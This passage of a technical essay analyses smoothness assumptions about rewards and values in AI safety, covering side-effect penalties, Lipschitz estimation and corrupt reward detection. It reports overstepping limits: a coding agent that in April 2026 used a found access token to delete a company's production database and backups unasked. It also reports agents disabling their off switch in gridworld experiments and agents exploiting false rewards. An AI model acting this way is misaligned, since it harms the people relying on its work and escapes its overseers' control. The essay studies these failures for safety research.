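If a network put cell 10 at a distance of 118 from F, the longer direction would give a Lipschitz constant of only 0.86. The reward would look fairly smooth, but only because of how the network was trained.

### Limiting only gains or only losses

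The designer could instead keep both distances and limit how the reward changes in one direction. *Functional analysis in asymmetric normed spaces* (2010) calls a function f semi-Lipschitz if, for some constant L and all points x and y,

f(x) − f(y) ≤ L · d(x, y).

This definition differs from the usual one only in having no absolute value on the left. *Smooth semi-Lipschitz functions and almost isometries of Finsler manifolds* (2019) distinguishes forward and backward semi-Lipschitz functions. Reversing the direction of all distances turns each kind into the other. Mathematicians have also studied which preferences a semi-Lipschitz utility function can represent. The application to an agent's rewards below is a short calculation from the definition, not a published theorem.

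Over the step distance, there are two one-way conditions:

- Limited gains: r(t) − r(s) ≤ L · d(s, t).
- Limited losses: r(s) − r(t) ≤ L · d(s, t).

The corridor satisfies the first condition with L = 0.1, even with F included, because each step to the right gains 0.1, the fall gains nothing, and there is no way out of F. The second condition requires L = 101 because of the fall. The ordinary Lipschitz constant is the larger of the two, 101.

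For safety, what matters is how bad an untried state could be. Suppose the agent knows all the transitions in the corridor but only the rewards of cells 1 to 9. If losses are limited, an untried state x can't be much worse than a known state y from which the agent can get there:

r(x) ≥ r(y) − L · d(y, x).

With L = 0.1, the reward of F would have to be at least 0.7, since F is two steps from cell 9. A designer would want this kind of guarantee, but it is false because the fall violates the condition. With the correct constant of 101, the lower limit is −201.1 for F and −100.1 for cell 10. Both limits are true, but they would give the agent reason to avoid cell 10 as well as F.

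If only gains are limited, the distance in the inequality runs the other way:

r(x) ≥ r(y) − L · d(x, y).

Cell 10 is one step from cell 9, so with L = 0.1 its reward must be at least 0.8. The agent cannot get from F to any known cell, so the reward of F has no lower limit. Limited gains therefore protect the agent only where it knows a way back. An agent that relied on this condition would correctly conclude that it can safely try cell 10 but has no assurance about F.

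But the limited-gains condition excludes sudden recoveries. If the agent can step from a state with reward −100 to one with reward 0.5, the reward rises by 100.5 in one step. A moment of agony that ends at once therefore violates the condition, and so does a goal that is worth nothing until the agent reaches it.

If no reward is negative, the optimal value satisfies a version of limited gains. This is the earlier inequality V*(s) ≥ γⁿ · V*(t), where t is n steps from s.

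The two conditions are easy to confuse. *Functional analysis in asymmetric normed spaces* proves that f is semi-Lipschitz exactly when −f is semi-Lipschitz over the reversed distance, so a designer who switches from rewards to costs without reversing the distance will assume the wrong condition. One-way smoothness also permits jumps in continuous spaces. *A functional characterization of isometries between non-reversible Finsler manifolds* (2024) shows that real-valued semi-Lipschitz functions are only semicontinuous, so they can jump in one direction but not the other.

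### Penalising the loss of options

Limited gains protect an agent only where it can return, so a natural approach is to penalise missing ways back directly. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for how far its current state deviates from a baseline state. They treat the choice of baseline and the measure of deviation as separate problems.

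Their simplest measure, unreachability, depends on how hard it is to get back to the baseline. In a deterministic environment it equals 1 − γ_rⁿ, where n is the number of steps back and γ_r is a discount factor, which is the bounded distance. It has the same weakness. Every irreversible change gets the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

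Relative reachability counts how many options the agent has lost. Let R(s; x) be the discounted reachability of x from s, which is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can't get there. The penalty for being in s when the baseline is b is

(average over all states x) of max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 ).

Without discounting, an agent in cell 10 can reach all 11 states of the corridor, and an agent in F can reach only F. Falling instead of staying put therefore has a penalty of 10/11. Moving left has no penalty, because the agent can undo it. Calculating these penalties doesn't require knowing the reward of F.

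The choice of baseline also causes problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to stop irreversible changes that it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated grids, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo what it was rewarded for achieving. In another grid, agents earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put it back on the belt to fall.

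Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. To catch delayed damage, they also simulate what happens afterwards if the agent does nothing more. With this baseline, relative reachability gave near-optimal results in all three main environments. Unreachability failed in the environment where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. But they tuned the weight of each penalty using the designer's true preferences. A designer who needs such a penalty would not have those preferences in usable form.

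Doing nothing can also be harmful. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving along a winding road and will crash if it does nothing. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car removes no options, so the agent is not penalized for it.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachability with the ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalises changes in how well it could do on each:

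penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |,

where Qᵢ is the best achievable value under the i-th auxiliary reward. The auxiliary rewards can be random. From cell 10 the agent can go to whichever cell pays best, but in F it has to accept whatever F pays, so the fall changes most of the Qᵢ. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, five random reward functions were enough to make agents avoid side effects that nobody had described to them.

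The penalty covers increases in an agent's options as well as decreases, because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps more options than one that accepts it. Krakovna and colleagues found that, when the baseline was never acting, agents disabled their off switch if they were penalised only for decreases, but not if they were penalised for any change.

Turner and colleagues' basic version still failed a similar test because of a delay. Disabling the switch one step before shutdown incurs a penalty of only 1 under an auxiliary reward for staying on. Comparing the agent's future if it stays on with its future if it is shut down would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with their γ of 0.996. They propose catching such effects by simulating further ahead, which requires a good model of the environment.

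Other methods estimate from experience which transitions are hard to undo. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) trains a function that tends to rise along less reversible transitions and penalises the agent for those rises. Reversibility-Aware Exploration, which *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses for comparison, trains a network to predict whether a transition is more likely than its reverse.

Such estimates depend on the behavior of the agent that was recorded. If it moves right until cell 10 and then stays there, the recordings include steps from cell 9 to cell 10 but none back, so this harmless step looks irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that methods of this kind look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they can miss a longer route back, and that they use a single threshold for every situation. It proposes estimating directly how often the agent returns, and rolling the agent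 back after a bad step. Rolling back requires restoring a saved state, which is often impossible outside a simulator.

### Irreversible acts that people want

These methods measure the loss of options, which can be large even when no value is lost. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Breaking the eggs is irreversible, but the person who ordered the omelette doesn't want them back. They argue that penalizing the loss of options is better than banning it, because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. The agent would walk around a vase to avoid the penalty for breaking it, but would still break the eggs to make the omelette.

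This works if the reward for the task is reliable, but it can fail if the reward isn't. Suppose a proxy in the corridor gives F a reward of 2 per step. Under the proxy, moving right from cell 10 is worth 19 and staying there is worth 10. Relative reachability applies one penalty of 10/11 times the penalty's weight. This has to exceed the gain of 9, so the agent stays only if the weight is above 9.9.

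If the proxy is right, the penalty keeps the agent from a better place. If the true reward of F is −100, the same penalty saves it from a loss of 909. The transitions and the proxy are identical in both cases, so no weight lets the agent go in the first case and stops it in the second.

Finishing a task can incur as large a penalty as a disaster. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the episode ended when the agent reached its goal, so the agent could no longer pursue any of the auxiliary rewards. Finishing therefore earned a reward of 1 but incurred a scaled penalty of λ, the full penalty weight. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished.

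Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people most value being able to reach, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. This would help with the eggs, but it would also bring back part of the problem the penalty was supposed to avoid, because the designer would again need to know what people value.

A better defence is that one of the two mistakes is much worse than the other. Turner and colleagues assume that the designer will notice and correct errors in the reward, so an agent that keeps its options open can still do well later. They suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In the corridor, staying put when F is good loses 9, while moving right when F is bad loses 909, so staying put is better unless F is almost certainly good. But the penalty doesn't prevent harm that leaves the agent's options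 intact, such as pain that passes or a door the robot locks on someone else.

### A database deleted in one call

In April 2026, a software agent took a step of this kind at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent deleted the company's main database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted them. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours.

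Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token for the whole account on the user's computer and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but it treated the deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent directly by a program took effect at once. Earlier that month, another customer had asked Railway to recover a lost volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee replied that a deletion by direct command was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated.

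Railway, the hosting company, nevertheless recovered all of PocketOS's data, according to Abdelwahab. The step distance counts only the agent's actions, and the agent could not reverse the deletion, so the distance would have been infinite even though Railway could still repair the damage.

A reachability penalty might not have stopped the agent, because such a penalty depends on the agent's prediction of what an action will do. If the agent wrongly expected the deletion to be harmless, the calculated penalty would have been small. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes the agent as writing afterwards that it had "guessed instead of verifying", though a language model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what led to the action. A ban on permanent deletions would have prevented the deletion, but it would also have blocked the scripts that legitimately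 use the same command.

Railway changed the dynamics instead. Deletions by direct command now also take effect only after 48 hours, and the customer can undo them until then. Abdelwahab says the aim is to put the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible". A mistaken command can still take a business offline in one step, but the loss becomes permanent only two days later.

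## What if the jump is rare?

An agent like the one at PocketOS can send many harmless commands before it sends one that destroys a database. Recordings of its behaviour may therefore contain few disasters or none. The Lipschitz constant does not depend on how rare disasters are. A designer might replace the constant with an average over transitions, or try to estimate the constant from recordings.

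### Smooth on average

Learning theorists have a good reason to prefer averages. One pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else, so *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) instead averages the function's steepness over the distribution that the data come from. According to *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness* (2023), this average can be infinitely smaller than the usual constant and still limit the error of a learned function. But this error is also averaged over the data distribution, so mistakes in a region that the data hardly ever visit barely affect it.

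Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, uses a version of this idea that is based on an environment's dynamics. The Dirichlet norm of a reward r is defined by

‖r‖² = E[ (r(s) − r(s′))² ] + c · E[ r(s)² ],

where s and s′ are consecutive states in the recordings and c is a small positive number. The first term is the average squared change of reward per transition. The second is there because the first is zero for every constant reward.

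Suppose we have a million recorded transitions from the corridor. In all but one, the agent moves to a neighbouring cell, which changes the reward by 0.1. In the other, it falls from cell 10 into F. The ordinary steps contribute 0.1² = 0.01 to the first term, and the fall contributes 101² / 1,000,000, or about 0.0102. The average is 0.0202, the same as in a corridor without a ledge where each step changes the reward by 0.142. The fall multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 1,010 but multiplies the average squared change by only about 2.

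The first term is closely related to the graph Laplacian. We can treat the states as points in a network and weight each link by how often the recordings use it. The Laplacian Δ then compares the reward of a state with the average reward of the next state:

(Δr)(s) = r(s) − E[ r(s′) | s ].

If s and s′ have the same distribution, expanding the square gives E[ (r(s) − r(s′))² ] = 2 · E[ r(s) · (Δr)(s) ]. When this value is small, r changes slowly along common transitions, which is why researchers often use the Laplacian to find features for reinforcement learning.

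Ollivier notes that long recordings nearly meet the condition on the distributions, if one neglects the first and last state of each. In the corridor, the last state matters because the recording ends in F, so F appears once as a next state and never as a starting state. The two sides of the formula then differ by about 100² / 1,000,000 = 0.01. The Laplacian side gives 0.0102 instead of 0.0202, which leaves out almost everything the fall contributed.

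Even the correct average is of little use for judging an agent that behaves differently from the recorded one. An agent that starts in cell 1 and always moves right falls on its tenth step. The average squared change over those ten steps is about 1,020, compared with 0.02 in the recordings. If a new policy makes every transition at most 100 times as often as the recorded policy does, its average is at most 100 times as large. But a designer can seldom guarantee that limit on transitions, because the agent is supposed to find better behaviour than the recordings contain.

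### Preparing for rewards that nobody has specified

Ollivier uses the Dirichlet norm to train agents like those of Touati and colleagues, which take on a new reward without further learning. To train an agent for this directly, we need a prior, a probability distribution over the rewards it might get. Ollivier considers three main kinds:

- White noise, in which the reward of each state is independent of all others.
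- A Dirichlet prior, with density proportional to exp(−‖r‖²/2), which favours rewards that change slowly over time.
- Scattered sparse rewards, which are zero except at a few random states.

Under the Dirichlet prior, very large jumps in reward are typical at rare transitions, even though the prior sounds like a mathematical form of the assumption that rewards are smooth. If a transition makes up a share p of the recordings, the prior penalizes its squared jump with weight p, so a typical jump is about 1/√p. (This is exact in the corridor if c is negligible, because only one route connects any two states.) Steps between neighbouring cells each make up about a ninth of the recordings, so a typical jump there is about 3. For the fall, it is about 1,000 and is as likely to be a gain as a loss. Rescaling the prior changes both numbers but not their ratio. A drop of 101 at the fall is therefore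 unremarkable under this prior.

The scattered prior also allows extreme rewards in rare states. It samples states in proportion to how often they occur in the recordings, then sets each one's reward to a random weight divided by that frequency. If F makes up a millionth of the recordings, its reward is a million times its weight. But the prior samples F only once in a million draws, so training may never include such a reward.

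Ollivier proves that an agent can be trained directly to maximize expected performance under any of these priors. The agent summarizes a new reward with a few numbers that measure how well the reward matches a set of learned features. The best policy for each summary is the one that is optimal for the average of all rewards with that summary. With white noise or the Dirichlet prior, this gives a formula for expected performance that doesn't require sampling any rewards, and a similar formula covers scattered rewards. A designer who is unsure which prior is right can alternate between them during training.

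A rare disaster can disappear from the agent's summary of its task. In the white-noise version, the summary is computed from the average of the reward times each feature over the recordings. F has a reward of −100 and makes up a millionth of the recordings, so it adds only −0.0001 times the feature's value in F to each average. Unless a feature is huge in F, the summary is nearly the same with and without the disaster.

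Ollivier also finds that smooth priors can produce very narrow features. Suppose an agent can reach any state and stay there, cares about the distant future, and has only one feature. The best feature is nonzero in just two states, so the agent checks the reward in those two and goes to the better one. The Dirichlet prior only changes which two states are used. It favours states that are far apart, because neighbours have similar rewards and the agent would gain little by comparing them.

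Assuming sparse rewards instead doesn't necessarily help either. Ollivier found in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) that random goals, dense random rewards and scattered sparse rewards all lead to the same best features, provided that the agent stays close to the recorded behaviour. If the agent cares about the distant future, these features capture the slowly varying part of the reward, so they miss most of a narrow spike.

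A penalty on variance looks more promising for safety. Ollivier suggests penalizing policies whose performance varies greatly between the rewards that the prior allows. Under white noise, and ignoring what the summary reveals about the reward, this variance is

Σ_s d(s)² / ρ(s),

where d(s) is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in s, and ρ(s) is the share of s in the recordings. Staying in a cell that makes up a tenth of the recordings gives a variance of 10. Staying in F gives a million. The agent would avoid F simply because the recordings hardly ever went there, though it would also avoid harmless places for the same reason. Ollivier cautions that it is not obvious how to build this penalty into the training method, because adding it naively would distort the estimate of where the policy goes.

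### What 100,000 samples miss

The other option is to keep the Lipschitz constant and estimate it from data. If the fall has a probability of one in a million per transition, the chance that 100,000 transitions contain it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

In the other 90.5% of cases, the largest change in the recordings is 0.1, so the designer underestimates the constant of 101 by a factor of 1,010. The designer would need to record about three million transitions to have a 95% chance of seeing the fall at least once.

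The same rarity can make two states with very different values look almost identical. Suppose s and t have the same reward and lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, except that t also has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an outcome worth −10⁹. If no two states are more than one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states is at most a millionth. But with γ = 0.9, their values differ by about 0.9 · 0.000001 · 10⁹ = 900.

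This is consistent with the bound on value. The Lipschitz constant of the value is at least 10⁹ here, so at a distance of a millionth the bound allows a difference of at least 1,000, and the actual difference is 900. But a designer with 100,000 samples from each state will probably see no difference between them. Averaging outcomes doesn't help much either. The outcome of t has a standard deviation of about a million, so estimating its expected loss of 1,000 to within 100 takes around 100 million samples.

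Researchers estimate Lipschitz constants from samples anyway, because the constant is useful. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that a known constant can turn finitely many samples into a guarantee without exceptions, while other methods give only a probability. The samples must cover the space densely enough for the constant to limit what can happen between them.

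The usual estimate is the largest slope between any two samples. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, traces most methods for unknown functions to this idea, often with a safety factor. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) uses the largest slope to compare how sharply safe and unsafe controllers change from task to task. This is less risky than using it in a guarantee, because a comparison can be informative even if both estimates are too low.

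A more elaborate method tries to extrapolate beyond the observed slopes. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), whose own method requires knowing the constant in advance, suggests taking the largest slope in each of many batches of samples, fitting a curve to these maxima, and using the curve's upper end as the estimate. This can work if steep slopes come in all sizes. In the corridor, no slope lies between 0.1 and 101, so if the samples include no fall, every batch has a maximum of 0.1 and the estimate is also 0.1.

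A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the constant, which samples alone can't give, as the discussion of coarse-graining noted. Samples can give a lower bound with a stated confidence. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, finds one by taking the smallest constant that plausibly fits the data, and proves that it rises to the true constant as the number of sampled points grows.

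Some papers obtain upper bounds from samples by adding an assumption. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) cites a result that the largest observed slopes are valid upper bounds, with a stated confidence, under density assumptions it calls mild. This is appealing because the theoretical bound that the slopes replace grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

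Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, show what such an assumption has to provide. They choose the estimate from a list of candidate constants, taking the smallest one that is at least as large as every observed slope. Let Γ be the chance that two random points reveal that the next candidate below the right one is too small. With n random samples, the estimate is large enough with probability at least

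1 − (1 − Γ)^(n/2).

Γ is tiny when the jump is rare. If Γ is one in a million, 100,000 samples guarantee only a 5% chance of success, and guaranteeing a 95% chance takes about six million. A designer who doesn't know Γ can't tell how many samples are enough.

Even ordinary steep slopes are hard to find in spaces with many dimensions. Malherbe and Vayatis show that the chance of seeing a slope close to the true Lipschitz constant shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) considers a worst case in which the steepest slope occurs at a single point, and finding it takes two samples that land close to that point on opposite sides.

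Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, derive the smallest number of samples that any method needs. For noise-free samples from a cube with sides of length M, Huang's thesis gives the bound

n ≥ ( M · K / (20 · ε) )^d,

where d is the number of dimensions, ε is the permitted error, and K limits the function's second derivatives, which measure how quickly its slope changes. If ε is a thousandth of M · K, this is 50 samples in one dimension and about 10¹⁷ in ten. Huang and colleagues also give a method that needs no more than a constant multiple of this number for a given d. It divides the space into small cells, fits a straight line or plane to the samples in each, and takes the steepest.

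The bound K is also a smoothness assumption, and a stronger one. It rules out sudden changes in slope, such as the edge of a cliff, so a designer who doesn't know whether there is a cliff doesn't know K either.

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) tests what happens when the assumed constant is wrong. In one experiment, the slope in the tested region reached almost 32 times the assumed constant, but no pair of observations contradicted the assumption. The method certified a plan as safe even though the actual path ran into an obstacle. With noisy observations, it did not certify the plan, but only because the noise had widened its margin of error. When the assumed constant was halved, the check for contradictions detected the error in 9 of 140 conditions.

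### A spike in the agent's values

So far, the rare event has happened to the agent. The same problem arises if the agent's own values are wrong in a few rare states. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a mathematical version of Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. Having the wrong values is different from observing a false spike in the reward signal.

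In their model, a function f measures how much humans value each state of the world, and a function g measures how much the agent values it. Training ensures that g passes some test of similarity to f, and the agent then optimizes the world for g. As the agent's power grows, it puts more and more probability on states where g is close to its maximum. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if the expected value of f then falls to its minimum, whatever the starting distribution and however the agent optimizes.

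They begin with a world that has finitely many states, each with a value between 0 and 1. The test limits the share of states in which human values, f, and the agent's values, g, differ. If humans consider no state perfect (a value of 1), a single difference is enough for catastrophe. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four combined settings. Humans value three of these at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the agent agrees. The fourth makes two trains collide. Humans value it at 0, but the agent values it at 1 and chooses it. If humans consider some states perfect, a catastrophic g has to be wrong about all of these and at least one more, so a test can allow more differences and still rule out catastrophe.

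The result for continuous values bears directly on smoothness. A state is now a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and f and g are continuous functions that take every value from 0 to 1. The test requires that

P( |g(x) − f(x)| > α ) < β

for a state x drawn from some probability density. Cross and colleagues prove that for every f, and for any α and β between 0 and 1, a catastrophic g passes the test.

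Their proof constructs such a g. It starts with f and slightly raises its lowest values and lowers its highest, by at most α/2. It then adds a narrow spike that rises to 1 at a state where f is 0, and another that falls to 0 somewhere else, so that g still takes every value. Only the spikes can violate the tolerance α, and they can be narrow enough that the probability of sampling one is below β. But the top of the first spike is the only state where g equals 1, so a sufficiently powerful agent ends up at one of the worst states for humans.

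Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this g is "not particularly natural". They prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood requires a probability distribution over the functions that training can produce. They consider a distribution that favors simple functions, but the estimate then depends on the language used to measure simplicity and can be arbitrarily high or low.

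### What smoothness adds

The spikes are continuous but very steep. In one dimension with uniform sampling, α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, each spike can extend only about 0.00025 to either side, so the first has a slope of around 3,800. A limit on the slope would exclude that spike. The following extension of the theorem is a short calculation that does not come from the paper.

We measure the distance between two states by the largest difference in any single coordinate, and assume that f and g are both L-Lipschitz in this distance. This can be the step distance in different units. For example, if one action can change each coordinate by up to 0.01, in any combination, a distance of 0.09 corresponds to nine steps.

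Let b be a state where g reaches its maximum of 1. If g is catastrophic, f(b) must be 0, since otherwise an agent could settle in b and leave humans with more than the minimum. At a distance d from b, f is at most L · d and g is at least 1 − L · d. Therefore

g(x) − f(x) ≥ 1 − 2 · L · d,

which is greater than α whenever d < (1 − α) / (2L).

With L = 5 and α = 0.1, this radius is 0.09. A catastrophic g must therefore be noticeably wrong throughout a region around b, and a strict enough test excludes it. But in ten dimensions the region may be very small. If b is in a corner of the space, the region is a cube with sides of 0.09, which fills 0.09¹⁰, or about 3.5 · 10⁻¹¹, of the space. Under uniform sampling, β would have to be no larger than this.

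| Dimensions | Smallest share of the space | Random tests for a 95% chance of a hit | Tests on a regular grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 32 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.0081 | 370 | 36 |
| 5 | 5.9 · 10⁻⁶ | 510,000 | 7,776 |
| 10 | 3.5 · 10⁻¹¹ | 86 billion | 60 million |
| 20 | 1.2 · 10⁻²¹ | 2.5 · 10²¹ | 3.7 · 10¹⁵ |

The grid has six evenly spaced points per dimension, so no state is more than 0.083 from the nearest one. The grid needs far fewer tests than random sampling, but someone still has to judge how good each state is for humans. At one judgement per second, this would take almost two years for ten dimensions and over 100 million years for twenty.

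Passing the grid test would also guarantee little. It rules out the worst case, but the agent's favorite state could still have a human value of only 0.07. To guarantee at least 0.5, the grid needs 13 points per dimension, or about 138 billion points in ten dimensions.

The region can be small. Suppose that f is 1 except near two opposite corners, where it falls to 0 with a slope of 5. Let g equal f, except that g is capped at 0.9 everywhere but near one of those corners, where it rises to 1, also with a slope of 5. Then g is catastrophic, and it differs from f by more than 0.1 only within 0.09 of that corner.

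In this example, the harm can also appear suddenly as the agent gains power. The Boltzmann optimizer, one of those that Cross and colleagues describe, multiplies the probability of each state by e^(k · g(x)) and rescales, where k is the agent's power. If it starts from a uniform distribution in ten dimensions, the chance of ending up in the spike is about two in a million at k = 500 and over 99.999% at k = 800. Expected human value drops from nearly 1 to about 0.01 over the same range. Tests of the weaker agent would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

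Cross and colleagues therefore recommend limiting optimization, for example with a quantilizer, which chooses at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the very best. In the example, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of states has about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of picking a state where g exceeds 0.9.

A designer could also look for the spike directly. Human judgements are expensive, but g belongs to the agent, and a computer may be able to evaluate it cheaply. The designer could search for the states that g ranks highest and ask people only about those. Knowing a Lipschitz constant for g helps here, because it limits how high g can rise between the points already evaluated. But Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz show that the number of evaluations needed to find and certify the maximum of a Lipschitz function is nearly proportional to

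∫ dx / ( max g − g(x) + ε )^d,

where ε is the required accuracy and d is the number of dimensions. This is large if much of the space is almost as good as the maximum, as in the example, where nearly every state is only 0.1 below it.

If g is a neural network, the designer can get a Lipschitz constant for it without sampling. Huang notes that the network's weights give an upper bound, though usually a loose one, and that computing a tight bound is NP-hard even for simple networks. Human values have no weights to inspect, so the designer has to assume a constant for f or estimate it from samples.

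Smooth values can also be fragile without any spike, as in the earlier example of an agent that overlooked one of ten needs. Caring about the right things in the wrong proportions is enough. Elsewhere in their paper, Cross and colleagues suppose that human value and the agent's value both increase with each of several attributes. A restaurant agent, for instance, might care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but give up all satisfaction to serve more meals. More generally, for any combination of attributes in which none can improve without another getting worse, some such agent likes that combination best, however little humans like it. Cross and colleagues prove this with a function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between combinations of attributes, so a limit on steepness would not exclude it.

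The calculation for spikes also depends on f being smooth, which is the weaker half of the assumption. If f and g have different Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g, the radius becomes (1 − α) / (L_f + L_g). With L_g = 5 but L_f = 1,000, the radius shrinks from 0.09 to about 0.0009, and in ten dimensions the region can be as small as 3 · 10⁻³¹ of the space. The spike is then in the human values rather than the agent's, like the narrow crack in the floor from the earlier example.

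## Can smoothness expose a false reward signal?

If the true reward changes gradually from state to state, a sudden jump in the reward that an agent observes is probably an error. A designer could then use smoothness to find false rewards without knowing the true ones.

### When the agent observes the wrong reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, formalized this problem as the corrupt-reward MDP, an ordinary MDP with a second reward function. The agent sees only the observed reward, which differs from the true reward in some states, but the designer judges the agent by the true reward. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. They also describe a real agent that other researchers trained on a boat-racing game.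 It circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and scored highly while losing every race.

No agent can solve this problem without further assumptions. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing every possible world with a mirror image. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in the mirror image every true reward r becomes 1 − r, while the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret (the true reward it misses compared with the best policy) is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot may suspect that the shower's reward is false, but it can't rule out that the shower's reward is true and the reward for baking cakes is false.

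Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with at most two corrupt states in which even an agent that allows for corruption can settle in one of the worst states. With ten states that might be corrupt, its regret is 0.9 per step. The agent can learn the true rewards if it can also observe each state's reward from other states. If at most q states give corrupt observations, it needs to observe each reward from more than 2q states, so that a majority of the observations are correct.

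*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) relies instead on most reward observations in each state being correct. If they are, and there is no other noise, their median is the true reward. This handles occasional interference, but not a shower that produces a false maximum reward every time.

### Looking for spikes

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, use smoothness instead. They make three assumptions:

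- At least one state is clean, meaning that its observed reward is true.
- The true reward R is smooth, so that |R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of states. The designer supplies the metric d and scales it to fit the reward.
- Corrupt states stand out. Each has a higher violation score, even when compared only with clean states, than any clean state has when compared with all states.

The simplest violation score of a state x is the number of states y whose observed reward differs from that of x by more than d(x, y). Another version adds up the amounts by which those differences exceed d(x, y).

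The detection algorithm has three steps:

1. Calculate every state's violation score against all states and sort the states from highest to lowest.
2. Take the next state on the list and recalculate its score, ignoring the states already marked as corrupt.
3. If the new score is above zero, mark the state as corrupt and go back to step 2. If it is zero, stop.

Under the three assumptions, the algorithm finds exactly the corrupt states. They all come before the clean states on the list because they stand out, and each still conflicts with some clean state when the algorithm reaches it. Once the algorithm has marked them all, only clean states remain, and these don't conflict with each other because the true reward is smooth.

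The method then replaces the reward of each marked state with the lowest value that smoothness permits:

lb(x) = the largest value of R(y) − d(x, y) over all clean states y.

If at least one optimal policy never visits a corrupt state, any policy that is optimal under the new rewards is also optimal under the true ones. The new rewards equal the true rewards in clean states and never exceed them in corrupt ones, so the optimal policy that avoids corrupt states keeps its full score, and no policy scores higher than it would under the true rewards.

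Mancuso and colleagues tested the method on two five-by-five grids. The agent starts in one corner, and the true reward rises from 6 to 10 as it approaches the opposite corner. In the other two corners, the agent observes a reward of 11 instead of 6. An ordinary agent went to one of these corners and ended with a true reward of 48. With the method, the agent reached the optimum of 64 after 57,000 training episodes. An agent that could see the true rewards needed 31,410 episodes.

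In the second grid, two more cells with a false reward of 11 lie on the best route, so the condition for recovering the optimal policy doesn't hold. The agent still reached the optimum of 64, but it took about 94,000 episodes, compared with 45,000 in the first grid. It succeeded because each of the two cells is next to a cell with reward 9, so the method replaced the 11 with 9 − 1 = 8, the reward implied by the cell's distance from the goal. (The paper's diagram gives the true reward there as 6, but an optimum of 64 is possible only if it is 8.) These grids were an easy test because the replacement rewards were exactly right and every false reward was too high.

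### A real disaster in the corridor

The corridor with the ledge contains no false rewards, but the method wrongly identifies one. The method requires a metric, so we measure distance in steps, treat every step as reversible, and set the length of each step to 0.1. The rewards of the ten cells then satisfy the smoothness assumption exactly.

F has a reward of −100, which differs from every cell's reward by more than 100, although every cell is within a distance of 1 from F. F therefore violates smoothness with all ten cells, and each cell violates it only with F. The algorithm marks F as corrupt, finds no violations among the remaining states, and stops marking states. It then replaces the −100 with 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

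Moving right from cell 10 used to be 909 worse than staying there, and now it appears to be only 0.9 worse. An agent that always takes the best action will still stay. But learning agents often try other actions to see what happens, and an agent that does so here no longer has a strong reason to avoid the ledge.

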